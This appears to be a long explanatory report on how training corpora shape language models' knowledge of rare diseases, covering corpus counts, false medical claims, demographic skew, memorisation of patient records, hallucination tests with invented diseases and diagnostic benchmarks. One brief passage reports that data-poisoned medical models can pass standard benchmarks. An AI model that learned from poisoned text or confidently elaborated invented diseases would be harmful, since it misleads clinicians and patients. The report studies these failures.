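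However, OLMo was not simply doing the same calculation as the program. Both were right on 24.8% of the questions, while two unrelated methods with the same accuracies would both be right on 20.6%. The experiment shows that word association is enough to answer nearly half of these exam questions. It can't explain the scores of around 95% that models reached on MedQA in 2026, and nobody can repeat it with those models' own corpora.

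### False, skewed and missing facts

A model can also learn false claims from its training documents. *Diagnosing our datasets* examined 12 disputed or debunked claims by searching for documents where a claim's two key terms, such as "vaccines" and "autism", appeared within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o then classified up to 100 of these documents per claim as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither. Among the Dolma documents that took a side, 66% supported magnet therapy for arthritis and 61% supported a link between fluoride and cancer. The share was 31% for vaccines and autism, but that claim is discussed so often that an estimated 46,000 documents supported it, compared with 330 for magnet therapy.

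The team tested each claim on four general models, Alpaca, Flan-T5, OLMo Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct, in two ways. When the team asked directly whether there was any evidence for a claim, 85% of answers denied the claim and 10% supported it. When the team asked a leading question, such as how chelation therapy treats cancer, denials fell to 54% and support rose to 31%. (Chelation removes heavy metals from the body, and there is no reliable evidence that it treats cancer.) Models with extra medical training did no better overall, supporting 17% of the claims when asked directly and 27% when asked a leading question.

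None of the three models with open corpora denied the fluoride or magnet claims, which had the highest shares of supporting documents. That fits the idea that a model picks up whichever side dominates its corpus. Across all 12 claims, though, the correlation between the share of supporting documents and the models' support was only 0.28, which could easily be due to chance with so few claims.

More recent models have a related weakness. They can repeat a false medical claim when it appears in a realistic hospital note or a social-media discussion. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports this finding from a study published in February 2026, in which researchers ran more than a million prompts through nine leading models. The false claims were in the prompts, so even a perfectly clean training corpus might not prevent models from repeating them. Standard tests may also fail to reveal a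 corrupted corpus. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on corrupted medical text can match clean models on common medical benchmarks.

Individually accurate documents can together give a skewed picture of who gets a disease. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 89 diseases appeared in the Pile within 250 tokens of words for racial and gender groups. White people were the most-mentioned racial group for 87 of the diseases, and men were the most-mentioned gender for 59. The team then ranked the groups for each disease by the probability various models assigned to sentences linking the two. For 15 diseases, they could compare these rankings with US survey data, in which Indigenous Americans often had the highest rate.

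The comparison used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For the Pythia and Mamba models, trained only on the Pile, agreement with the survey was close to zero. Their rankings usually agreed somewhat better with the Pile, especially for gender. Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5 matched the survey no better. No model exceeded 0.35, and the median was −0.05. Neither post-training nor further pretraining on medical text corrected this. The language of the prompt also affected the rankings, with Qwen 1.5 favouring Asian people in English and Chinese, and Black people in Spanish and French.

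*Cross-Care* has two weaknesses that may make these results look worse than they are. The program counted words without checking their meaning, so "white blood cells" near a disease's name counted as a mention of White people. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal's sampling step avoids this kind of error. The other weakness is in the test sentences. One says that patients with a disease "are usually" from a given group in America, which describes who makes up most of the patients, while the survey gives the rate within each group. White Americans can be the majority of patients with a disease that is more common among Indigenous Americans, so even a perfectly informed model would disagree with the survey on some diseases.

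A corpus can also leave out one kind of fact more than another. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, checked whether Wikipedia articles and PubMed abstracts named the conditions that each of 574 drugs treats and the conditions that make it dangerous. For example, people with myasthenia gravis must not take ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic. Together, the two sources named 29% of the uses and 16% of the contraindications. Official US drug labels named both about equally often, so the contraindications were not just obscure facts.

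The team then gave five-option questions to Qwen 2.5 models from 2024. Accuracy on uses rose from 31.5% for the version with 0.5 billion weights to 49.8% for the one with 14 billion. Accuracy on contraindications never exceeded 27.2%, compared with 20% for guessing. Missing text does not seem to fully explain the gap, which remained for facts that Wikipedia does state. The largest model got 84.2% of those uses right and 40.0% of those contraindications. Contraindications may be harder to learn because they tend to appear in long lists of warnings. Rayeed and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation. They also found a similar gap in OLMo 2 and propose searching its public corpus next.

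### What further medical pretraining adds

If hospital language is scarce on the web, a developer can continue pretraining a general model on medical text. MedLingo gives a rough measure of the benefit, because the team tested several adapted models alongside the general models they came from.

| Adapted model | Added text | MedLingo before | MedLingo after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Me-LLaMA 13B | PubMed articles and abstracts, MIMIC hospital notes | 61% | 84% |
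| Meditron 70B | Clinical guidelines, PubMed articles | 73% | 81% |
| Clinical Camel 70B | PubMed articles, MedQA questions, chatbot conversations | 73% | 80% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Undisclosed | 64% | 64% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Undisclosed | 83% | 80% |

The first three models started from Llama 2 and improved, but OpenBioLLM started from Llama 3 and did not. Perhaps Llama 3's larger corpus already contained much of the information in the medical text, but neither Meta nor OpenBioLLM's developers have disclosed enough to check.

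Me-LLaMA made the largest gain, and it was strongest on the abbreviations that are common in hospitals but rare online. Its developers had trained it on notes from MIMIC-IV, which also supplied MedLingo's abbreviations, so it may have seen the notes used to build the test. Its 84% is good evidence that training on a hospital's notes teaches a model that hospital's shorthand, but weaker evidence that the model would understand a different hospital's.

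Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, measured how much medical text language models can reproduce word for word after further training on it. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training document and checked whether its continuation contained 30 consecutive tokens from the original. Meditron 7B reproduced such a passage for 10.48% of clinical guidelines, compared with 1.23% for Llama 2, the model it was built from. For full-text articles from PubMed Central, the figures were 0.25% and 0.18%.

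Meditron may still have learned from the articles despite the low figure, because a model can pick up a fact without being able to recite the sentence. Not all the text it memorized was useful. Of 800 memorized passages that the team read, 118 were about drugs and 39 about patient care, but 192 were copies of a single website disclaimer. After the team fine-tuned Meditron on exam questions, it still reproduced most of the same passages, with an overlap of up to 87%.

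Training on hospital records carries an extra risk, because the model can reproduce patients' private information. Li's team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health, which raised the share of cases where its first diagnosis was correct from 48.6% to 54.8%. In 10,000 outputs, the model also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected information, such as names and dates. A hospital would normally remove these details before training, but the team left them in to see how many would come out. Automatic removal can still miss some. When the team checked 200 outputs by hand, they found 30 details that their detection software had missed.

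Memorization can occasionally indicate what is in a hidden corpus. Before any medical training, Llama 3 8B reproduced 5.77% of the guideline passages, far more than Llama 2 7B. Meta may have included more guidelines in Llama 3's training data or repeated them more often. Llama 2 and Meditron each reproduced about 0.5% of abstracts from MEDLINE, the main part of PubMed. Li and colleagues take this match as a possible sign that Meta had already trained Llama 2 on the abstracts, but the evidence is weak because both figures are so low.

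### From open corpora to closed models

The general ordering of well-documented facts by document count is probably similar in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora assembled by different teams and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between their document counts. The open corpora also rely on Common Crawl, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If atrial fibrillation has a hundred times as many documents as some other heart condition in Dolma, it almost certainly has many more in OpenAI's corpus too.

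Those correlations are weak evidence about rare diseases, such as a syndrome with four case reports. Most of the trivia questions behind them concerned facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, and questions with none were excluded. When a disease has so little written about it, one website or one filter can determine whether a corpus has any relevant text. "AVSS", for example, has 12 documents in Dolma and none in C4.

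Closed corpora can also contain text that open ones lack, such as user conversations and licensed archives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have succeeded with "AVSS" because it was trained on such text, because it is better at learning from a dozen web pages, or because it worked out the meaning from the phrase in the question, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell which.

Developers also decide how much of each topic to keep. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix of web pages that would most improve a small model on particular benchmarks. For MMLU, a broad exam-style test, the best mix had extra science, history and health. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it had more pages on hobbies and fashion. Filters that select "high-quality" pages also shift the balance, even unintentionally. The share of health text in a closed corpus therefore depends partly on which scores the developer was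 trying to raise.

The age of a corpus also limits the comparison. C4 has no documents about Covid-19 because its text predates the disease. Similarly, a count of zero for a genetic syndrome in an old corpus may only mean that geneticists had not yet described the syndrome.

No fixed number of documents counts as enough. With 844 documents on advanced maternal age, one LLaMA model always failed and another nearly always succeeded. Current models differ from both in size and training, so a buyer can't apply a threshold from 2023 to them. Some of the methods also can't be used on closed models. Chen and colleagues left out models available only through a developer's interface because most developers do not reveal the probabilities that the test requires.

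Counting documents in open corpora is still an easy way to decide what to test first. A metabolic clinic could search Dolma for each of its diseases paired with the disease's most important features and drug warnings, then start by testing the pairs with the fewest documents. Pairs with many documents need some testing too, because the documents may be wrong. Thousands of web pages, for example, claim that fluoride causes cancer. The section on rare-disease cases covers whether a disease's rarity predicts failure in diagnosis.

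## Asking a model what it knows about each disease

Counting documents in an open corpus can suggest where a model is likely to be weak, but someone still has to question the model to check. Groza and colleagues did this for all 10,892 rare disease entries in Orphanet. They gave six models each entry's name and synonyms and asked for the main clinical features and causal genes. A clinic that treats thirty diseases could use the same procedure for those thirty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which the paper mostly calls GPT-4, are commercial models. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B have downloadable weights. The paper came out in December 2025, but its reference data date from March 2025 or earlier, and all six models now have successors.

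### Turning answers into standard terms

A model might write "fits that start in one part of the brain" where the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) has the term "focal-onset seizure", so the team had to translate the model's phrases into HPO terms before scoring them. They used a program called FastHPOCR to find ontology terms in the model's text, then had the three smallest models vote on each match and kept only the unanimous ones. When a phrase had no match, the small models suggested synonyms and the program tried again. A median of 95% of the phrases matched at least one term. The team checked a sample of 500 diseases by hand and found that 2.5% of the matches were wrong. They matched the genes manually.

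The unanimity rule keeps out bad matches, but it probably also rejects some good ones, so a model loses credit for those correct answers. Anyone repeating this on thirty diseases should have a geneticist do the matching instead.

### Two ways to score a list of features

The stricter measure is the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number of different features on either:

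J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Suppose Orphanet lists 15 features for a disease and the model lists 12, of which 3 are the same. Together they list 15 + 12 − 3 = 24 different features, so the index is 3/24 = 0.125. Short lists also lower the index. If all 12 of the model's features were on Orphanet's list, the index would still be only 12/15 = 0.8.

The second measure gives partial credit for near-matches, using the fact that the ontology is a hierarchy in which "focal-onset seizure" sits under "seizure". Each term t has an information content:

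IC(t) = −ln(number of diseases with t ÷ number of all diseases)

A feature that few diseases share has a high value. Two different terms earn the information content of the most specific ancestor they have in common. For each term on list A, the program finds the best match on list B and averages the results:

sim(A→B) = (1 ÷ |A|) × Σ (best IC of a shared ancestor, for each term in A)

It then does the same from B to A, and scales the result so that identical lists score 1:

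S = [sim(A→B) + sim(B→A)] ÷ [sim(A→A) + sim(B→B)]

(The paper's wording implies a denominator twice as large, but then no pair of lists could score above 0.5, and some of the published medians do.)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 of 8,000 diseases cause seizures and 80 cause focal-onset seizures. The information contents of the two terms are then 1.39 and 4.61. If the curated list has only "focal-onset seizure" and the model writes only "seizure", the Jaccard index is 0, but S is (1.39 + 1.39) ÷ (4.61 + 1.39) = 0.46. So a vague answer can still get a moderate similarity score.

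### What the six models recalled

| Measure | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Four open models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median Jaccard, all features | Below 0.10 | Below 0.10 | Below 0.10, and below 0.05 for three |
| Median Jaccard, Orphanet's frequent features only | 0.11 | 0.09 | Not stated |
| Median similarity | About 0.55 | About 0.55 | About 0.40 |
| Recall of causal genes | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.35 to 0.50 |

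For lists as long as those in the example, a Jaccard index below 0.10 means the model and the curators shared at most two features. Limiting the comparison to features found in most patients barely improved agreement, which is a bad sign because a clinician would most expect a model to get those features right.

The similarity scores look better partly because some answers are vague. Groza and colleagues report that the smaller open models wrote short lists made up mostly of general terms such as "global developmental delay". When the team raised the similarity required for a good match from 0.40 to 0.60, the number of diseases with a good match fell by more than half for every model. Hearing, eye, neurological and developmental features accounted for most of the mismatches.

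Neither measure has an obvious pass mark. The team tested whether the overlaps were larger than random draws from the ontology would produce, but that test is easy to pass because a few features, such as intellectual disability, occur in many genetic diseases. A harder test would score a model's list for one disease against the curated list for a different disease of the same type. If the score hardly changed, the original result would be evidence only that the model could recognise the type. It would also help to know how closely Orphanet's list agrees with the HPO annotations for the same disease, because two teams of experts won't choose identical terms either.

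The models did much better on genes, which have standard symbols. Every model also named genes that neither reference links to the disease, and its precision (the share of the genes it named that were in the references) was lower than its recall. The paper calls the recall figures medians, but they may be averages, because most of these diseases have a single causal gene, which a model either names or misses.

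### Why poor lists still worked in a ranking program

The team then used the models' lists to diagnose patients with LIRICAL, a program that estimates, for each disease in its reference data, how much more likely a patient's features would be if the patient had that disease. They replaced the HPO annotations it normally uses with each model's lists in turn, and ran it on up to 8,174 published cases. Curators had recorded each patient's features and diagnosis in a standard format called Phenopackets.

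With Claude's lists, LIRICAL ranked the correct disease first, in the top five or in the top ten as often as it did with Orphanet's. GPT-4o's lists did almost as well. All six models' lists did worse than the HPO annotations. But when the team gave the models the same cases directly and asked for a diagnosis, Recall@10 rarely exceeded 10%. Why could a model write a useful description of a disease but fail to name it when shown a patient who has it?

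LIRICAL itself is probably the main reason. It checks every disease on its list, whereas a model has to recall the right name out of thousands. LIRICAL also gives credit for related features, so a disease profile with only two exact matches can still rank above those of the competing diseases. The direct test was also strict about names. Under exact matching, a model that answered "developmental and epileptic encephalopathy" when the patient had type 4 got no credit, and recall rose when the team accepted the broader name.

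The direction of the question may matter too. Articles usually start with a disease and describe its features, while diagnosis starts with the features and works back to the disease. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could directly recall 82.9% of the facts it held when they asked in the order of the source text, and 74% when they reversed the question. Models did no worse on the reversed questions when given options to choose from. The gap in recall is far too small to explain LIRICAL's advantage by itself, but it is consistent with a model that has stored the association but can't produce the disease's name.

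The HPO annotations also had an advantage, because they share curators and source papers with the patient records. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point this out in *One Score, Two Decisions*, which uses a later release of the same patient collection. Their own program for matching patients to disease profiles had a Recall@1 of 25.6% on ultra-rare diseases after they removed features supported only by the patient's own case report, and as low as 5.2% under a stricter control. Orphanet is therefore the fairer comparison for the models' lists, and Claude's lists performed as well as Orphanet's.

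Nobody seems to have published a feature-by-feature repeat with the models of late 2026, but Yan, Su and colleagues at Vanderbilt University tried the ranking idea with models slightly newer than those in the original study. In *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition*, they asked Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek R1 for a full profile of each disease under ten headings, from synonyms to prognosis. They asked for exhaustive detail on symptoms and warned each model that it would "be penalized" otherwise. Their system, GEN-KnowRD, then ranked diseases for each patient description, using either these profiles or reports from the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD), a US patient organisation.

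| Source of the disease profiles | Recall@1, all cases | Recall@1, cases outside the PMC set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NORD reports | 83.7% | 54.6% |
| One model's profiles | 84.9–86.0% | 55.3–57.8% |
| All four models combined | 87.0% | 58.6% |

The models' profiles were at least as useful as NORD's, though for any single model the difference is only a point or two. NORD also didn't write its profiles for a ranking program, whereas the models were prompted for the kind of list that helps one. The much lower scores in the last column probably don't mean that the models had memorised the other cases, since the system did just as badly there with NORD's text. Those cases may be harder. The Vanderbilt results support the finding that models can write profiles good enough for ranking, but a profile can help the system rank the right disease first and still contain false statements. To look for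 those, the team wrote a rubric for clinicians to score accuracy separately from completeness, usefulness and specificity to the disease.

### Why a low score is usually an underestimate

Groza and colleagues say their results may be a lower bound on what models can do. They used one prompt for all diseases, without retrieval, and none of the six models reasons at length by default. Different wording, another attempt or more reasoning might have produced features that the models had learned but did not list.

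Of these, reasoning seems to matter most. In the Wikipedia tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning let models recover 40–65% of the facts they held but could not recall directly, and at most a fifth of those they did not appear to hold. The gain was largest for obscure facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, it was 20.1 percentage points on the least-visited pages and 11.3 on the most-visited. Wording mattered surprisingly little, with no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons between questions that stuck closely to the source text and more natural ones. That may not be true in medicine, where one disease can have half a dozen names.

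Reasoning can help a model recall a fact even when the fact takes no working out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two causes. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, whatever their content, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. But if the model makes up a related fact, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. For a rare disease, reasoning should therefore help the model recall some features but also introduce some errors, so an evaluator should run the probe both with and without reasoning.

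A probe can also overestimate what a model has learned, because many disease names indicate the disease's features. Coxopodopatellar syndrome is named after the hip, the foot and the kneecap, so a model with no training data on the disease could still list abnormalities of all three. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examined this kind of guessing with invented drugs. Annotators checked 70 answers in which models had treated an invented drug as real, and found that 78.56% contained facts about real drugs. Often the model had mistaken the invented name for a brand name or alias of an existing drug and listed that drug's properties. For diseases, an evaluator could make up a name from the same Greek and Latin roots and check how many of the real disease's features the model still lists.

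### Errors, or facts nobody has curated yet

Features that models list for a disease can be real even when Orphanet omits them. Groza and colleagues collected 1,300 features that GPT-4o and Claude had listed for genetic diseases, each affecting a part of the body for which Orphanet lists no features of that disease. They expected these to be the features most likely to be made up, and reviewed 130 by hand to see how many were real. Published case reports supported 42.3%, another 27.0% were already in OMIM, and 30.7% were invalid. One of the supported features was nephronophthisis, a kidney disease, in cranioectodermal dysplasia. Some of the invalid features were still consequences of the disease, such as breathing difficulties in a severe developmental syndrome.

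The paper concludes that some apparent hallucinations are facts the databases don't yet include. The examples support this, but the 42.3% may be too high. A single case report is weak evidence for a "core feature", because a patient with a rare disease can also have an unrelated problem. For the median disease, the team's automated search of PubMed abstracts found support for none of the extra features. But that search was strict, since it excluded full articles and required three small models to agree, so the true share is probably between the two results.

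They also argue that a suggestion deserves more confidence when several models make it independently. But GPT-4o and Claude aren't independent, because they trained on much of the same web. The features they added that neither the databases nor PubMed abstracts supported had a median Jaccard overlap of 0.23. The two models agreed with each other on these unsupported features about twice as well as either agreed with the curators on documented ones. The researchers accept that many of the shared unsupported features are probably errors.

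An experiment in Sweden shows how two chatbots can arrive at the same false answer. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by screens, and described it in blogs and preprints. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* dates the announcement to 2024. The preprints stated that the whole study was made up and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says that chatbots still began to suggest the condition, usually after ruling out more ordinary explanations, and that a peer-reviewed article cited it as real. Some of the chatbots may have found it by searching the web rather than from their weights. Either way, a doctor who got the same answer from two of them would have had only one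 original source for it.

One result suggests, without relying on a reading of the literature, that features are more credible when models agree on them. Groza and colleagues took the features that both commercial models had proposed and added them to Orphanet's profiles, which improved LIRICAL's ranking of patients' diseases. Adding them to the HPO annotations also helped, but only by about 0.5%. This suggests that some of the features are real, although the patients came from published reports that the models may have seen in training. Unpublished patients, or case reports that appeared after the models' cutoff dates, would provide a cleaner test. Until someone runs it, curators can reasonably use agreement between models to choose which features to look up first, but it gives clinicians little reason to believe a feature.

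### Asking the same question again

Asking a model the same question ten times, each in a fresh conversation, helps tell well-learned facts from guesses. The model should name a gene it has learned well nearly every time, while a guess is more likely to vary. Calderon and colleagues collected eight answers to each question and gave credit only if more than half of the gradable ones were right. Testing a leading model on all 2,150 of their facts cost about $500, so a clinic could afford to repeat questions this way for the diseases it treats.

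Consistency isn't proof, because a model can repeat the same mistake. The closest medical evidence comes from *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), in which models had to supply the code for a phrase in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms. GPT-5.2 invented a few codes that came up again and again, followed by a long tail that appeared only a few times each. Real codes followed the same pattern, so frequency alone could not separate the two. (These were repeats across different phrases, not ten answers to one question.)

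The same study found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how often a concept occurs in 100,000 discharge summaries and how often models invented a code for it. This is weak evidence against the link between corpus frequency and accuracy, because the words hospitals use most are often rare on the web.

### Asking how sure the model is

An evaluator can also ask the model for its confidence in each answer, and should check both the calibration and the discrimination of those scores. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It discriminates well if it tends to give its right answers higher scores than its wrong ones, even if all the scores are too high. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

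Jiang and colleagues asked models for five ranked diagnoses, each with a confidence, for every patient in a sample of 2,000. The stated confidence was far too high on ultra-rare diseases. Discrimination, or how well confidence separated correct diagnoses from incorrect ones, ranged from near chance to 0.90 (Qwen2.5-VL-32B). Llama 3.1 8B's confidence values were so uniform that its "most confident" group could not be made smaller than 92% of cases, and its first diagnosis was right in 5% of that group.

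Even 0.90 is little help if the model is rarely right. Suppose its first diagnosis is correct in a share p of cases, and the clinic wants to rely on it only in the most confident share c. Then the best possible accuracy in that group is

min(1, p ÷ c)

Qwen2.5-VL-32B diagnosed 4.3% of ultra-rare cases correctly. If a clinic used only the tenth of the model's diagnoses with the highest confidence scores, at most 43% of them could be correct, even if the scores ranked every correct diagnosis above every wrong one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning diagnosed 22.4% correctly, so every diagnosis in its top tenth could be correct, but only if its confidence scores rank correct diagnoses above wrong ones.

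Models can also be asked to rate their knowledge of a subject before they answer questions about it. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (Münch, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with bacteria, which pose a similar problem to rare diseases because little has been written about most species. The study asked 22 models to rate their knowledge of 3,884 species as none, limited, moderate or extensive. GPT-4 chose "extensive" for 111 species, and its ratings followed the number of Google results fairly well (rank correlation 0.70). The smaller GPT-4o mini chose "extensive" for 1,391 species, and its correlation was only 0.36. All 22 models gave the same rating for just 91 species. Self-ratings that are informative in one model may be nearly uninformative in a cheaper version from the same developer.

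### Asking about diseases that don't exist

The most direct test for guessing is to ask about something invented, since the only right answer is "I don't know of it". Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented disease, sign or laboratory test, and gave them to six models. Depending on the model, 50–82% of the answers elaborated on the invented detail. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* quotes an answer that described the invented Helkand disease as "a rare genetic disorder characterized by intestinal malabsorption and diarrhea". A warning in the prompt cut the average rate of such answers from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable words, made no significant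 difference.

Münch and colleagues got much better results from some models by asking directly. They made up 200 species names from English words, Latin, or parts of real names, and asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each species. The prompt told the models to answer "NA" if a species wasn't real. GPT-5 answered "NA" for 97.5% of the names. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the six models in the Orphanet study, did so for 8%, so its feature lists for real diseases deserve little trust unless checked.

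The two studies used different models, but the questions probably account for much of the gap. GPT-5 was explicitly invited to reject the name, while the patient cases presented the invented disease as an established fact. The patient cases are closer to what happens when a doctor has misheard a diagnosis or misread a letter, but evaluators should use both kinds of question.

Some of the mistakes in such tests matter far more than others. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, 100 questions about orthodontics in May and June 2026. Forty-five of the questions deliberately mentioned something that doesn't exist, such as a made-up bracket system. They counted a hallucination in 89.8% of the answers, mostly because of references they could not verify. By their definition, 13.0% of the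 answers contained an error that could change treatment. The models tended to make these serious errors on the same questions, which is another reason not to treat agreement between them as confirmation, although under the scoring rules serious errors could be counted only on certain questions.

The invented disease names have to be new. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that diseases from published fiction have probably appeared in training data, so a model may recognise them. For the same reason, bixonimania no longer works as a test, and neither does any list of fake diseases once it is online.

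A model can also do well at rejecting fakes by rejecting everything obscure. GPT-5 nano scored highest of the 57 models on the invented species, at 99.5%, but it answered "NA" for about twice as many real species as most other models did. A clinic should therefore test the model on a mix of invented diseases and real ultra-rare ones, and record how often it accepts the fakes and how often it fails to recognise the real ones.

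## Testing diagnosis on rare-disease cases

A model may describe a rare disease well and still fail to name it when given the case of a patient who has it. To test diagnosis directly, researchers describe a real patient with a confirmed diagnosis and ask the model for a ranked list of possible diseases. The main score is Recall@1, the share of cases in which the correct disease comes first. Recall@1 ranged from 19% to 82% in the results that Nguyen and colleagues pooled in their March 2026 meta-analysis. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in how researchers built their tests.

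### Choosing the cases and marking the answers

Many studies draw on RareBench or the Phenopacket Store. RareBench, which *RareAgents* (2024) describes as the first benchmark for language models in this field, combines several older sets of cases. They include 624 cases that scientists uploaded to RAMEDIS, 370 published cases from a set called LIRICAL (the same name as the ranking program), and 88 cases from an outpatient clinic in Hannover. The Phenopacket Store is the collection of published cases, recorded as HPO terms, that Groza and colleagues used. The release that Jiang and colleagues used in August 2026 has 10,374 cases. Every patient in it has a confirmed diagnosis, so it can't test whether a model detects that no known disease fits.

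In *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) expected hospital cases to be the hardest and cases from research papers to be the easiest, because authors tend to write up typical patients. The results for their system, DeepRare, roughly followed that order. Its Recall@1 was 78% on MME, a set of 40 cases from papers, and 29% on 1,875 patients from a Boston hospital. But it reached 58% at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, slightly above the 56% that Nguyen and colleagues list for it on LIRICAL.

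Researchers also choose whether to describe cases in standard terms or free text. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) used a program to turn each case into a short prompt with the patient's sex and age, followed by the features that doctors had observed or ruled out. This makes cases comparable but drops anything without an HPO term. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss with its own model, RareSeek-R1. The model ranked the correct disease first for 68.4% of patients when given their full hospital notes, and for 19.2% when given only the phenotypes that another program had extracted from those notes.

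Some of the missing information was ordinary evidence, such as family history or the course of the illness. But the notes could also include genetic findings and treatments, and the mention of an infusion made for one disease nearly identifies that disease. A score on full notes may therefore overstate how well a model would diagnose a patient at the first appointment.

The number of cases per disease also affects scores. RAMEDIS has 624 cases but only 74 diseases, so a model that has learned a few of those diseases well can get many cases right. MAC Medline, a set of recent case reports, has 302 cases and 301 diseases. RareArena has 22,901 cases and 4,597 diseases. On RareArena, *DxDirector* reports 33.0% for o3-mini, which reasons before answering, and 24.1% for GPT-4o, which does not.

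Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a correct diagnosis. Bardet-Biedl syndrome can result from faults in any of at least 22 genes, and OMIM gives its genetic forms separate numbers. Doctors can't reliably distinguish these forms by symptoms alone, so Reese and colleagues accepted the general name for any of them. That seems fair when the model has no genetic data. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, physicians also accepted broader categories and gave credit for a correct answer anywhere in the model's list.

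Human graders can be inconsistent. Reese and colleagues cite a study in which two graders agreed on only 66% of their scores for 80 published cases. Exact matching by computer is consistent but harsh. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, tested GPT-5.4 on 150 cases of diseases that they could not link to an Orphanet entry. It scored 10.7% when another model judged its answers and 6.0% when a program required the exact OMIM number.

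### The pooled results

Nguyen and colleagues took 19 results from 15 eligible studies, covering 39,529 cases. The pooled Recall@1 was 43.3% (95% confidence interval 35.1% to 51.6%). Eleven of the 19 results came from systems built on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced. Where a paper reported several figures, the team used those in the abstract, where authors tend to put their better results.

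The team also calculated I², which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, and got 99.6%. With so much variation, 43.3% is a poor forecast of how a particular product would do in a particular clinic.

All 19 results were at high risk of bias, 18 of them because the test cases might have been in the models' training data. None of the studies tested a system prospectively on patients who did not yet have a diagnosis, or measured whether it shortened the time to diagnosis. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) has since reported a randomised trial with physicians, but the researchers assigned each physician five cases.

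The largest difference was between the two main collections. Pooled Recall@1 was 52.0% on RareBench and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, which has a higher share of ultra-rare diseases. A test's mix of diseases can change a score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model ranks the correct disease first in 20% of ultra-rare cases and 60% of all others. If a share s of the test cases are ultra-rare, its expected score is

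score = 20% × s + 60% × (1 − s)

The model scores about 39% on a test where 53% of cases are ultra-rare, like the Phenopacket Store, and about 59% on one where only 2% are, like a set based on the Chinese Rare Disease List. A clinic that mostly sees ultra-rare metabolic diseases should expect a score closer to 20%.

### Does rarity predict failure?

The studies of rarity measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Groza and colleagues found no link between a disease's prevalence, which is a count of patients, and how well models listed its features. The corpus studies by Kandpal and by Jia counted documents instead, and found that models do better on facts and terms that appear in more of them. Nguyen and colleagues' meta-analysis found lower diagnostic scores on collections with more ultra-rare diseases, but those collections also differ in many other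 ways.

| Collection | Ultra-rare diseases | Cases per disease | Recall@1, models alone | Best augmented system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 2.3 | 64.5% | Not tested |
| RAMEDIS (part of RareBench) | About 5% | 8.4 | 35.5–42.5% | 72.6% |
| MAC Medline | 30.1% | 1.0 | 16.2–19.7% | 34.1% |
| LIRICAL (part of RareBench) | About 45% | 1.5 | 25.7–38.1% | 56.0% |
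| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 7 or more | 15.4–23.6% | 41.4% |

The share of ultra-rare diseases can't explain the whole gap in scores between RareBench and the Phenopacket Store. Other diseases make up 70.7% of RareBench and 47.2% of the Phenopacket Store. If a system never diagnosed an ultra-rare disease correctly, a score of 52.0% on RareBench would become about 35% on the Phenopacket Store, well above the actual 21.7%. This estimate treats shares of diseases as shares of cases, which is only roughly right. Part of the remaining gap comes from the systems tested. Two of the six RareBench results came from augmented systems, which had extra tools or steps, while both Phenopacket Store results came from models alone.

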